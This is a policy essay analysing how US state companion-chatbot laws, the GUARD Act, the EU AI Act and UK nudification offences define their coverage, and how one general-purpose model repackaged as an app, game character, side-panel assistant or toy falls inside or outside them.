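# Repackaging general AI models to fall outside rules scoped by product category

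## One model, many products: how AI laws choose what they cover

Companies can build one general-purpose AI model into many different products. The same model can help a student with chemistry, handle returns for a furniture shop, voice an innkeeper in a video game, or talk to a small child from inside a plush bear. Most of the chatbot laws that US states have passed since 2025 regulate a kind of product rather than the model. That product is usually the companion chatbot, a conversational AI system that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. The laws exclude other kinds of product, such as customer-service bots, game characters and assistants inside other software.

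Legislators often write rules for product categories. This works for cars and toasters because one can't be sold as the other. But companies can sell the same general-purpose model as different products, so the same words, from the same model to the same person, may fall under a law in one product and outside it in another. A company might choose a product's form because the rules for it are lighter, which is called regulatory arbitrage. The gap exists even when nobody intends to use it. A game studio, for example, may give its innkeeper character a long memory and a kind voice simply because players like that.

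### What turns a model into a product

The developer is the company that makes the underlying model, and the operator is the company that offers the finished product to the public. Sometimes one company does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A toymaker that wants a talking bear will more likely pay a developer for access, normally through a programming interface, which lets the toymaker's software send text to the model and get text back. The model at this point can answer almost any question, but it has no name, no set purpose and no record of who is asking. The operator then adds instructions, a persona, memory, filters, an interface, a device and marketing, which together make up the deployment wrapper.

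Only some parts of the wrapper change what the system can do, and memory is the clearest case. In the simplest arrangement, a model keeps nothing between requests, so the operator's software has to resend the whole conversation with each one. For the bear to recall on Friday what a child told it on Monday, the operator must store notes and add them to Friday's request. Steinberg (2025), in *AI Is Moving Into Physical Products, And Out of Regulatory Reach*, argues that a device with such a memory can create "an unprecedented illusion of care and continuity". Connections to outside tools also add abilities. Steinberg's example is the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the developer Anthropic that lets chatbots call other software and carry context across sessions. He expected that the same approach could turn a bracelet with one narrow AI feature into an agent with memory and tools. Some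 operators go further and train the model on their own examples, which changes the model itself.

An operator's instructions are ordinary text that its software puts ahead of the user's words in every request. They might tell the model that it works for a furniture shop, should help with orders and should stay off other subjects. Instructions change what the system usually does but not what it is able to do. A model told to stick to furniture orders can still console a grieving customer, and may well do so if the customer turns the conversation that way. A persona is normally more text of the same kind, giving the model a name, a history and a manner of speaking. It mostly changes how the system comes across, though an affectionate persona will also make its replies more affectionate.

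A filter is a separate program that reads the user's message or the model's reply and blocks or replaces it. An operator can use one to show a crisis-line number whenever a user mentions suicide, without changing the model.

That leaves the interface, the device and the marketing, which are mostly presentation. But a toy without a screen cannot show a link to a helpline, and people may respond differently to the same words from a different device. Steinberg cites a 2024 study in which children aged three to six were more likely to trust a friendly robot than a human. Marketing does not change the software. A company could rename its "AI friend" a "reflection journal" and ship the same code, and some laws would still take the new name into account.

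### The parts of a statute's scope

A law's scope is the set of conditions that determine whether it applies. In the chatbot laws, scope has four parts: the covered product, the exclusions, the party that owes the duty, and the event that triggers the duty. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, is an example.

Which products a law covers depends on how it defines them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. Other states word their definitions differently, and the differences matter a good deal.

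The laws also exclude certain kinds of product. SB 243 excludes customer-service bots, certain video-game bots and stand-alone voice assistants. MultiState's survey of the state laws, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), gives a longer list of what most of them exempt: business productivity and research tools, internal company systems, tools for programmers, virtual assistants, and AI features inside games or other software. Some exclusions depend on who provides the chatbot, so the same bot from a different provider would not be exempt. California passed a second statute in September 2026 that, as *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) notes, also exempts colleges that offer a chatbot solely for educational use and employers that provide one to their own staff.

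The duties nearly always fall on the operator. In California that means anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) compared the statutes of eleven states and a Hawaii bill then awaiting signature, and found that all twelve make whoever offers the bot to users responsible for compliance, whatever the underlying model. So a developer that sells access to a hundred operators does not take on these duties for their hundred products. Each operator has to work out alone whether its product meets the definition, and many will know far less about the model's behaviour than the developer does.

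Within a single law, different duties can have different triggers. Some apply when the operator puts the product on offer. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) notes that states usually make a protocol for handling suicidal users a precondition for offering the chatbot. Other duties start during use, such as when a user expresses a wish to die, or when three hours have passed and the operator must remind the user that they are talking to a machine. In most states, the extra protections for minors start only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. California's second statute drops that condition, so operators there will have to determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child. It also requires operators that admit children to complete a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified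 chatbot.

An exclusion frees the operator from every duty in a chatbot statute, however grave the user's message was, while a trigger that never occurs frees it from only one. An operator that escapes the statute is still subject to other laws, such as the general consumer protection laws under which eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). But such suits come after the harm, whereas a chatbot statute sets requirements for the product beforehand.

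### Why companion chatbots, and how many laws

Legislatures took up bills on companion chatbots because teenagers who had used chatbots died. OPB's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes several of the cases. Juliana Montoya of Colorado was 13 when she began talking to chatbots from Character.AI, whose users create AI characters and chat with them, and she died by suicide in November 2023. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died in 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI bot. Adam Raine, 16, died in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Character.AI settled with the Montoya and Setzer families in January 2026, and Google, a defendant in similar suits, also settled that month, while Washington's legislature was taking up its own bill, according to Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026). By September, plaintiffs had filed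 at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harms from chatbots, and Congress had not passed a law on them.

Character.AI sells characters and fits the word "companion" well, but ChatGPT is a general assistant that Raine happened to confide in. A law that covers only products built for companionship would reach Character.AI and could easily miss ChatGPT. OPB reports that some of the laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the most popular chatbots.

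Tobey and colleagues count twelve states that had companion chatbot laws by late 2026. Three of the laws are already in force, including Hawaii's, which the governor signed on July 14, 2026 (Hawaii State Legislature, *Relating to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The other nine take effect in 2027, and WashU Law lists exact dates for four of them.

| State | When the law takes effect |
|---|---|
| California | January 1, 2026; second statute January 1, 2027, with most of its duties from July 1, 2027 |
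| New York | In force; second statute January 1, 2027 |
| Hawaii | In force |
| Oregon, Washington | January 1, 2027 |
| Idaho, Nebraska | July 1, 2027 |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island | 2027 |

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) gives a higher count, 16 laws enacted in 15 states by late August, because it includes statutes on chatbots in general and on mental health bots, which adds Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. The autumn signings in California and New York increase the number of laws but not the number of states. A later edition of the tracker counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states for the year, and more of them may become law. In September, Pennsylvania's House voted 133 to 70 to pass a chatbot bill that would impose fines of up to $100,000 per day for each violation, and sent it to the Senate (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *House passes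 kids' chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness*, 2026).

Who is covered also matters more than it did a year ago. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), the first laws, California's SB 243 and New York's 2025 law, mainly required a notice that the user was talking to AI and a referral to a crisis line. An operator outside those laws avoided few obligations. From July 2027, an operator in California that allows children on its chatbot will have to conduct risk assessments, undergo independent audits and provide parental controls, unless its product is exempt. New York's second statute prohibits a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature when a companion chatbot talks to a minor, including any suggestion that the bot has emotions or an actual relationship with the child.

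### One sentence, four products

A worked example makes the differences between these laws easier to see. Take one general-purpose model and let operators sell it in four forms:

- (a) a chat app, where the user opens a window and types about anything;
- (b) a character in a video game, say the innkeeper, whom players can talk to between quests;
- (c) an assistant in the side panel of a web browser or document editor;
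- (d) a talking toy for young children, with a microphone, a speaker and no screen.

These products are all realistic. OpenAI and the toymaker Mattel announced a partnership on interactive toys in 2025, and browsers and word processors with a built-in chatbot are common. Suppose that all four products remember the user from earlier conversations, since memory can matter to the legal test and the comparison would be less clear if only one of them had it.

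A user now tells each one, "I don't think anyone would care if I wasn't here anymore." Each replies, "I'd care. I'm always here for you. Do you want to tell me what happened?"

The reply is kind, but it is a problem for an operator covered by one of the twelve laws. All twelve require a protocol that detects expressions of suicidal thoughts and refers the user to help, whatever the user's age, and this reply includes no referral. One missed referral may not amount to a violation, because the statutes require a protocol and reasonable efforts rather than perfect results, but an operator whose product routinely answers this way would struggle to show either. If the user is a child in New York after January 1, 2027, "I'd care" is a second problem because it suggests that the bot has feelings. Neither problem exists under these statutes if the product is exempt.

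There are decent reasons for a law to treat the four products differently. The line typed into a document editor might be dialogue for a short story. A player might say it to the innkeeper in character. The toy's user may be four years old and believe that the bear is alive, which is a reason for stricter rules rather than an exemption. But these reasons depend on the user's situation, and a product category is only a rough guide to that, since some people who type the line into a document editor will mean it.

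The question is when a product's form changes how the law treats the same reply, and whether anything about the user's situation justifies the difference.

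## Four ways to define a regulated chatbot

An exclusion matters only if the product meets the law's core definition, which legislators have written in several ways. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, sorted the bills then pending into eleven types: five for chatbots in general, three for companion chatbots and three for mental health chatbots. The companion types use different tests. A capability test depends on what the system can do, a behaviour test on what it does in conversation, and a design-intent test on what its makers designed or marketed it to do. A fourth approach, the conversation test, does not require companionship and covers services available to the public that mainly simulate human conversation. Gluck and Fryc list it under chatbots in general.

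The classification dates from February 2026, and some laws as enacted belong in a different category from the one it gives them. For example, it lists Washington's bill with New York's, but the text Washington enacted in March reads much more like California's, and *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) groups it with California's.

### The capability test: California

To meet the definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a product must be an AI system with a natural language interface, give "adaptive, human-like responses", and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The last requirement includes "exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The statute defines none of these phrases, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out in *State Spotlight*, a comparison of the California and New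 York laws.

Because of the word "capable", it is enough to show that the chatbot could befriend someone, even if it never has. The operator's description of the product makes no difference.

The word "including" is less clear. It may mean that the statute requires both human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship, in which case a chatbot that keeps no memory of its users falls outside it. But "including" often introduces examples, and on that reading a chatbot with no memory could still qualify by meeting someone's social needs in a single session. Eichen and Leong treat the relationship as a requirement. Washington's wording, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), avoids this ambiguity. It leaves out social needs and separately requires that the system "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple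 interactions".

Connecticut also belongs in this group. The phrases that Eichen and Leong quote from the Connecticut, California and Washington statutes concern whether a system can give human-like responses and sustain a relationship, not whether it was designed to.

### The behaviour test: New York and Oregon

New York's 2025 law, whose text is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), covers AI systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by doing three things:

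- retaining information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalise the exchange and keep the user engaged;
- asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user;
- keeping up an ongoing dialogue on matters personal to the user.

The statute joins these with "and", so a system has to do all three to be covered. The definition also has a design element, so it is less purely a behaviour test than the label suggests. An operator could admit that its system does all three and still argue that it designed the system to help with homework, not to simulate a relationship.

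Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) keeps this structure, including the word "designed", with small changes. The relationship may be platonic, intimate or romantic, and the unprompted questions need only "suggest or concern emotional topics", which is probably a little looser than New York's wording. For example, "Did you sleep all right?" might suggest an emotional topic without being an emotion-based question. Georgia, Hawaii and Rhode Island use the same approach, according to Eichen and Leong.

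Eichen and Leong expect the requirement of unprompted questions to be the main limit on these laws, because a system that never asks such questions may fall outside them. General assistants mostly wait for the user to bring something up. An assistant with a memory might open the next conversation with an unprompted "How did the interview go?", but whether that question is based on emotion is debatable. Gluck and Fryc note that bills in Virginia and Tennessee did not require the questions to be emotional, so those bills would have avoided the debate.

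### The design-intent test: the GUARD Act

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* is the model for the design-intent test. As introduced on October 28, 2025, the bill defined an AI companion as a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, therapeutic communication or other personal or emotional interaction.

Proving what a company designed its product to do usually means looking at its instructions to the model, training examples, internal plans and advertising. Public remarks can also help. Knobbe Martens quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, previewed a version of ChatGPT that could "act like a friend". If an operator doesn't mention friendship, a regulator has less evidence of that intent, even if users befriend the product just as readily.

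The current bill no longer contains this test. Senator Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026. The committee replaced the whole text and sent the bill to the full Senate on May 11. Under the new definition, a chatbot is an AI companion if it simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user. It can do this by showing "persistent responses suggesting affection or attachment" or engaging in interactions that involve the user's emotional disclosures. It can also do this by presenting a persistent persona and holding itself out as a "sentient being, fictional character, or social entity". The amended bill therefore combines a behaviour test with a test of how the chatbot presents itself.

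The amendment also made the companion definition more important. The original bill required operators to verify the age of everyone who used any AI chatbot. The new text requires age verification only for AI companions, which operators must keep minors from using. Operators of a general assistant that falls outside the companion definition would therefore not have to verify ages, though every publicly available chatbot would still have to disclose that it is not human.

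The GUARD Act is not law. By late August the House had passed a competing bill, the KIDS Act, and Senate committees had approved two other chatbot bills, according to Gluck and Fryc's tracker. State legislatures have not enacted the original GUARD Act wording either, since none of the bills that Gluck and Fryc classed as intent-based in February appears among the tracker's enacted laws. Design intent remains mainly as one element of laws like New York's and Oregon's.

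### The conversation test: Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska

Colorado's governor signed a broader kind of law on May 29, 2026, with duties that begin on January 1, 2027. Its official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), defines a regulated chatbot as an AI system that is open to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through adaptive text, images or sound. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* uses nearly the same wording but covers a "software application, web interface, or computer program" rather than a system. Eichen and Leong put Iowa and Nebraska in the same group. Nebraska adopted its version through the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which also regulates farm data.

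The core definition does not require memory, emotion or a relationship, so a chatbot that discusses only football could meet it. But these laws then exclude many products. Idaho's has nine exclusions, including one for products designed for a narrow and discrete topic, which would probably cover the football chatbot. The word "primarily" also limits the definition, though it is hard to say what a general-purpose model is primarily for.

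Utah's HB 286, a proposal that Gluck and Fryc included in their February classification, would add the number of users to the definition. It would cover chatbots that give human-like responses, are likely to be used by minors, and have at least one million monthly active users. Companies could not change that number by rewriting their marketing, and small operators would avoid the cost of compliance. But a toy with 200,000 users would fall outside the law even if millions of people used the same model through other products, unless the law counted users across all products built on that model.

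### The four products under each definition

The table applies each core definition, before any exclusion, to the four products in the running example. All four remember the user and give the same comforting reply. The answers are interpretations of the legal text, and a court could disagree with several.

| Definition | (a) Chat app | (b) Game innkeeper | (c) Side-panel assistant | (d) Talking toy |
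|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test (California) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Behaviour test (New York, Oregon) | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not | Probably |
| Design-intent test (GUARD Act as introduced) | Unclear | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| GUARD Act as amended in May 2026 | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| Conversation test (Colorado group) | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |

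California's definition distinguishes least between the products. The reply is decent evidence that each of them can meet a social need, and they all have the memory to carry on a relationship. The strongest case for exclusion is for the side-panel assistant, since it has no character or face, but "I'd care" is a fairly human thing to write.

New York's definition is harder to apply because the example does not settle it. "Do you want to tell me what happened?" is an emotional question, but it responds directly to what the user just said, so the result depends on what each product does at other times. A bear that greets a child with "I missed you! Were you sad today?" is asking the sort of question the statute describes. The innkeeper may ask every traveller what troubles them, but the question is addressed to the player's character, and a conversation about the character's troubles may not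 concern matters personal to the player. The chat app mostly waits for the user to start. The side-panel assistant has little reason to ask about feelings, and its operator can plausibly say it designed a tool for reading and writing.

The two versions of the GUARD Act differ most over the chat app and the side-panel assistant. Under the original, their operators could say they had designed an assistant, and the advertising would probably support that claim. Under the amended text, the statement "I don't think anyone would care if I wasn't here anymore" is an emotional disclosure, and both products engage with it. It is unclear whether a brief exchange in a document editor simulates a relationship or an emotional interaction in the sense the bill requires. The innkeeper and the bear also have lasting personas, which could be enough to meet the definition.

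For the Colorado group, it matters what counts as the system. Conversation is a small part of what the whole game does, but nearly all of what the software running the innkeeper's dialogue does. Idaho's "computer program" leaves more room for counting the whole game as the system, while Colorado's "artificial intelligence system" points towards the dialogue software. The same question arises for an assistant inside a browser. The bear is easier to classify because it mostly talks.

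### How to take a product out of the definition

To escape one of these laws without giving up the model, an operator could switch off the memory, remove an ability or rewrite the marketing.

Switching off memory should take any of the four products out of New York's and Oregon's definitions, because the product would no longer retain information from earlier sessions. It should also work in Washington. In California, the result depends on whether sustaining a relationship is a requirement or an example, and in the Colorado group switching off memory makes no difference. It is also unclear what counts as switching memory off. A chat app that stores old conversations and lets the user reopen them can send the whole conversation back to the model without a separate memory feature. Knobbe Martens notes that New York does not define "prior interactions or user sessions". If each message counts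 as an interaction, a chatbot that remembers only the start of the current conversation also retains information, and few people would want to use a chatbot without that ability.

The main way for an operator to take a chatbot outside California's definition is to actually remove one of its abilities. Instructing the model to handle only furniture orders would probably not be enough, because the model would keep its other abilities, but a filter that reliably blocked everything else might be. This favours the capability test, because the operator has to change what the product can do for the user, which is presumably what the legislature wanted.

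In New York, by contrast, the easiest ability to remove is asking emotional questions unprompted, and instructing the model not to ask them may be enough. The model will sometimes ask them anyway, but the statute covers systems *designed* to simulate a relationship in this way, and the instruction is good evidence that the operator did not design its system to do so.

Rewriting the marketing does not change whether a chatbot meets California's core definition. It would have helped most under the original GUARD Act, where advertising a "reflection journal" instead of an "AI friend" would weaken the evidence of intent. It may help a little in New York for the same reason. Under the amended GUARD Act, new advertisements would probably not exempt a talking bear that still introduces itself by name and tells the child it loves her. Under the Colorado group's definition, an operator would do better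 to restrict public access or to put the chatbot inside a larger program that does many other things.

New York's definition is easy to escape because it joins its elements with "and". A product falls outside the law if any one element is missing, so the operator can change whichever is easiest and keep the other two. Each extra element joined by "and" narrows the law and adds another way out. Joining elements with "or" has the opposite effect, because the operator then has to remove every one of them. The amended GUARD Act uses "or" for some of its elements, so an operator that drops the persona still has to deal with affectionate replies and emotional disclosures. But the bill always requires that the product simulate a relationship or emotional interaction, and the operator can argue that its product simulates neither.

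The maker of the bear in New York could add an instruction never to raise the subject of feelings first. The bear would still remember the child, talk with her for hours about her family, and say "I'm always here for you" when she says she is sad. But the maker would have a good argument that the bear is no longer an AI companion, and if the argument succeeded, the maker would have none of the duties in the 2025 law. The change might do some good, since a toy that keeps asking a child about her feelings could make her more dependent on it, but it wouldn't help a child who brings up the subject herself.

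### When the definition catches too much

Companies have the opposite complaint about California. In September 2025, before the governor signed SB 243, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025) that the bill's definition could cover ordinary business assistants. Its examples include a shopping assistant that remembers preferences between visits, a bank's bot that helps customers manage stress and set goals, and a "study buddy" that encourages students to keep going. Few people would call these companions, but they are friendly and remember the user, which may be enough to meet the definition.

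Others read the statute similarly. Gluck writes that the capability approach may cover tutors and assistants even if companionship is not their main function. Eichen and Leong think it will likely cover many general-purpose chatbots now in use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) raises the question of whether a customer's repeated visits to a company's chatbot could count as a sustained relationship.

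The complaint is right about the wording but probably overstates the danger. Crowell & Moring stress that individuals can sue for at least $1,000 per violation and that damages "can be massive". But SB 243 lets only people injured by a violation sue, and it would be hard to show that a shopping assistant injured someone by failing to mention that it was software. The law's main duties are also fairly modest. Operators of chatbots that admit children will face a heavier burden under California's second statute, so the study buddy's operator has more reason to worry than the bank.

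A deeper problem with using capability to draw legal lines around general-purpose models is that they can do so much. This problem arose with another bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. The Forum reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on the grounds that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban". SB 243 uses capability only to decide which products it covers, so the consequences are milder. But its core definition still rules out very few products built on a capable model, so it relies mostly on its exclusions to narrow its scope.

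In its advice to companies, Crowell & Moring suggests limiting what the chatbot can do or "clearly documenting its primary purpose as customer service or technical support". Limiting the chatbot could take it outside the core definition. Documenting its purpose doesn't change what it can do, so this can help only with the exclusion for bots "used only for" customer service and similar work. Even then, showing that this is the bot's primary purpose may not be enough.

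## "Only", "solely" and "primarily": what purpose wording does to a general model

California's exclusion for bots "used only for" customer service depends on the word "only". Lawmakers use "only", "solely", "exclusively" and "primarily" to define a law's coverage or its exemptions by a product's purpose. These words suit products with one use. Because a general-purpose model has many uses, "only" narrows the law when it appears in a coverage clause and broadens it when it appears in an exemption.

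### Why "only" works in both directions

Let P be the set of purposes that a product serves, and let X be the purpose that a law names.

1. A law that covers products whose sole purpose is X applies only when P = {X}.
2. A law that exempts products used only for X exempts them only when P = {X}.
3. Adding a second purpose, Y, changes P to {X, Y}, which no longer equals {X}.
4. So the first law stops covering the product. The second stops exempting it, and applies if the product meets the core definition.

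An app that only makes fake nude pictures could therefore escape a sole-purpose ban by adding a birthday-card maker. A shop's returns chatbot could lose a sole-purpose exemption if the shop also offers it as a companion.

The logic is sound, but it is hard to say what belongs in P. Customer service is one purpose if it includes chatting with customers and two if the chatting counts separately. A court might ignore the birthday cards because the operator added them for show. P could also mean either the purposes the operator intends or everything users do with the product, and these can be very different with a general-purpose model.

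"Primarily" is a looser condition than "solely" because X only has to outweigh the other purposes. Adding a minor purpose Y therefore doesn't change whether the condition is met, which makes a coverage clause harder to escape and an exemption easier to keep.

### Customer service and productivity

California's SB 243 exempts a bot "used only for" customer service, "a business' operational purposes" or several similar tasks, including technical assistance and "productivity and analysis related to source information". The tasks are alternatives, so a bot that handles both returns and technical questions presumably stays exempt. A general assistant that people ask about anything does not qualify, even if they use it mostly for productivity.

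The furniture shop's bot is a harder case. Suppose a customer returning a bed mentions that her husband has died, and the bot talks with her about him for an hour. The statute doesn't specify whether the customer's use or the shop's use counts. If the shop's use counts, it keeps its exemption, but if the customer's does, the conversation is a use other than customer service and the shop loses the exemption over something it never planned.

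The neighbouring exclusion for game characters supports the second reading. It applies only if the character "cannot discuss" self-harm and certain other topics, so the legislature knew how to make an exclusion depend on what a product is unable to do, and it did not do that here. However, the widow may need a crisis line as much as any user of a companion app.

The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims calls the exempt customer-service bots "single-interaction chatbots", but the exclusion contains no such limit, so a service bot that remembers every past complaint can qualify. The term "operational purposes" is also loose. A company that sells companion bots could argue that running them is an operational purpose, though a court would almost certainly reject that argument because it would exempt the products the statute is about.

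In the New York State Senate's text of the 2025 law, the business's use is what counts, because the law exempts a system "used by a business entity solely for customer service". A shop still uses its bot for customer service even if a customer talks to it about her husband. A separate exclusion covers systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity.

New York also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance. This wording is much looser, because it omits "solely" and doesn't require the user to be a business. The operator of a general assistant sold to the public could rely on this exclusion by showing that it built and advertised the assistant mainly as help with work. New York is therefore stricter with the furniture shop than with the general assistant, which seems backwards,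 since people are more likely to have long personal conversations with the assistant.

Colorado's bill relied more on what a program was designed to do. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as the House amended it on April 20, exempted programs "primarily designed to provide commerce-related or transactional assistance", including customer service. The Senate amended the bill again before it passed, so the enacted wording may differ. Under the House version, the widow's conversation would not matter, because the shop designed the bot to sell furniture.

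The same version set a stricter test for a chatbot on "a narrow and discrete topic", such as football. It would have been exempt only if it could not produce sexually explicit content or keep up a dialogue about suicide or self-harm, a condition that did not apply to the furniture bot. The exclusion for productivity tools was narrower than New York's. It required the operator to primarily design and market the product for commercial use by businesses, so an assistant aimed at consumers would not have qualified.

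### What "primarily" measures

"Primarily" does not specify what to measure. "Primarily designed" refers to the operator's intent, and "and marketed" adds its advertising. Colorado's core definition, "primarily simulates human conversation", refers to what the system does. Operators control much of the evidence about design and marketing because they write the design documents and advertisements. They have less control over how people use the product, though they usually hold the only records of that use. A test based on use would be unstable, because an exempt product could become regulated if its users became lonelier and used it differently.

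It is also unclear what unit to judge, as with the Colorado group's core definition. Knobbe Martens point out that Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a companion feature with two animated characters, Ani and Rudy. Ani on her own is a companion, although Grok as a whole is a general assistant. New York exempts a "system", which could mean the model, the app or the character. Colorado's House version used different units within one definition, defining the regulated service as an "artificial intelligence system" but exempting a "software application, web interface, or computer program".

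One version of the New York State Senate's *S. 9051*, a bill on "advanced chatbots", handled this better. Its exemption applied where the chatbot "is made available to covered users solely for the purpose of" customer service or similar tasks. That wording applies to each deployment separately, so the same model could be exempt in the furniture shop and covered in the developer's own app.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a general assistant has a million conversations a day, of which 3% are emotional or companionate, 45% are help with work or research, and 52% are about other things. Its companion characters account for 20,000 of the conversations, and 18,000 of those are emotional.

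| What is counted | Emotional share |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 3% |
| Time, if emotional conversations last ten times as long | 24% |
| Users with at least one emotional conversation in a month, at 20 conversations each | 46% |
| Conversations with the companion characters | 90% |

The 24% is 300,000 units of time out of 1,270,000. The 46% is 1 − 0.97²⁰, which assumes that every conversation is equally likely to be emotional, regardless of the user. Some people probably have many emotional conversations and others have none, so the true share of users would be lower.

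If "used only for" refers to what users do, the assistant fails the test at 3%, and would fail it even at 0.01%. If "primarily" refers to use of the whole app, companionship is clearly not the primary use, but New York's exclusion requires that work and research be the primary use. At 45%, they may well be the largest category but are not a majority, and the statute doesn't specify which it requires. If "primarily" refers to use of the companion characters alone, the exclusion almost certainly fails. If only design and marketing count, the usage figures aren't decisive, though they may be evidence of what the operator intended.

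In this example, only 3% of conversations are emotional, but that is still 30,000 a day. New York's companion law doesn't cover any of them if the operator can show that it designed and marketed the assistant mainly for work.

### Research and military exemptions in the EU

The EU's AI Act has two purpose-based exemptions that remove a system from the whole Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. The first exemption covers AI systems and models that their makers "specifically developed" and put into use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general-purpose model built for sale doesn't qualify, even if a particular laboratory uses it only for research, because it wasn't "specifically developed" for that purpose. A system that a university builds on top of the model for its own experiments might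 qualify. If the university then supplied that system to a hospital for treating patients, the exemption would end because research would no longer be the system's sole purpose.

A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Developers can therefore work on an unreleased general-purpose model without claiming that its sole purpose is science.

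The simple argument, in which a second purpose brings the whole product under the rules, does not hold for the military exemption. That exemption applies to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The words "in so far" let a court separate one use from another. If a developer sells the same system to an army and a bank, the army's use can be exempt while the bank's is not. If the army also starts using it to screen applicants for civilian office jobs, the Act can apply to the screening but not to the army's military uses.

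AI that serves as a safety component of certain products can fall into the Act's high-risk class. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, exempts systems "solely used" for non-safety tasks such as user assistance or convenience. The exemption doesn't cover any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if it is described as a convenience feature.

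The research and military exemptions don't cover Grok, because xAI offers it to the public for all sorts of uses. That leaves the question of whether rules aimed at one harmful purpose apply to it.

### Nudification tools: two ways to cover a general generator

Nudification tools use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. Some do little else, but a general image generator can make the same pictures if its operator allows it. The social network X launched Grok's image-editing feature in December 2025. In a letter of February 3, 2026, published in TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026), British lawmakers cited a Center for Countering Digital Hate estimate that Grok had generated three million photorealistic sexualised images.

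The UK government was already planning to ban nudification tools. According to MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026), the technology minister, Liz Kendall, told a parliamentary committee in January that the ban would apply only to apps whose sole purpose was to generate fake nude images without consent. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, warned that this might leave out multi-purpose systems such as Grok. She was right by the argument above, because Grok also answers questions and draws landscapes, which means P contains more than X.

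SWGfL, a British online safety charity, understood the government's test to be "primary purpose" and objected to that too, because a service could call nudification a feature and "embed it among other tools". A "primary purpose" test would still cover an operator that added one token function, but a large general product would easily fall outside it, because fake nudes could number in the millions and still be a small share of its output.

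The government dropped both phrases. In February, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) said in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the new offence would capture "all intimate image generators", including AI models and bots, whether or not the people depicted had consented. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it a crime, from June 29, to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the thing was made, adapted or supplied for that use. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to create such images without consent.

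A second purpose no longer exempts a tool, but "for use as" still requires some connection to purpose. A shop that sells kitchen knives doesn't supply them for use as weapons, even though it knows that a few buyers will use them that way. xAI could say the same of Grok. A prosecutor would answer that the circumstances include how often people use the tool to make such images, what the company knew, and whether it kept the image-editing feature running. Since "thing" includes a service, the prosecutor could also argue that the thing is that feature rather than the whole of Grok.

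The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the offence in terms of a tool that "can generate" the images. That wording would clearly include a general image generator without effective safeguards, but the statute doesn't use it. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) takes the narrower view that the offence targets software designed to strip clothes from images.

Parliament's debate on a similar offence, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, which also uses "for use" wording, favours the narrow view. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones complained that the bill "remains silent on general-purpose models" that people can manipulate into producing such images, and gave Grok as an example. An amendment listed in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* would have required providers of other generative AI services to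 assess that risk. Its sponsors evidently thought the offence covered only models designed for the purpose. The nudification offence is probably somewhat broader because of its reasonable-person test. A case against Grok's image-editing feature seems arguable, though a case against the underlying model would be much weaker.

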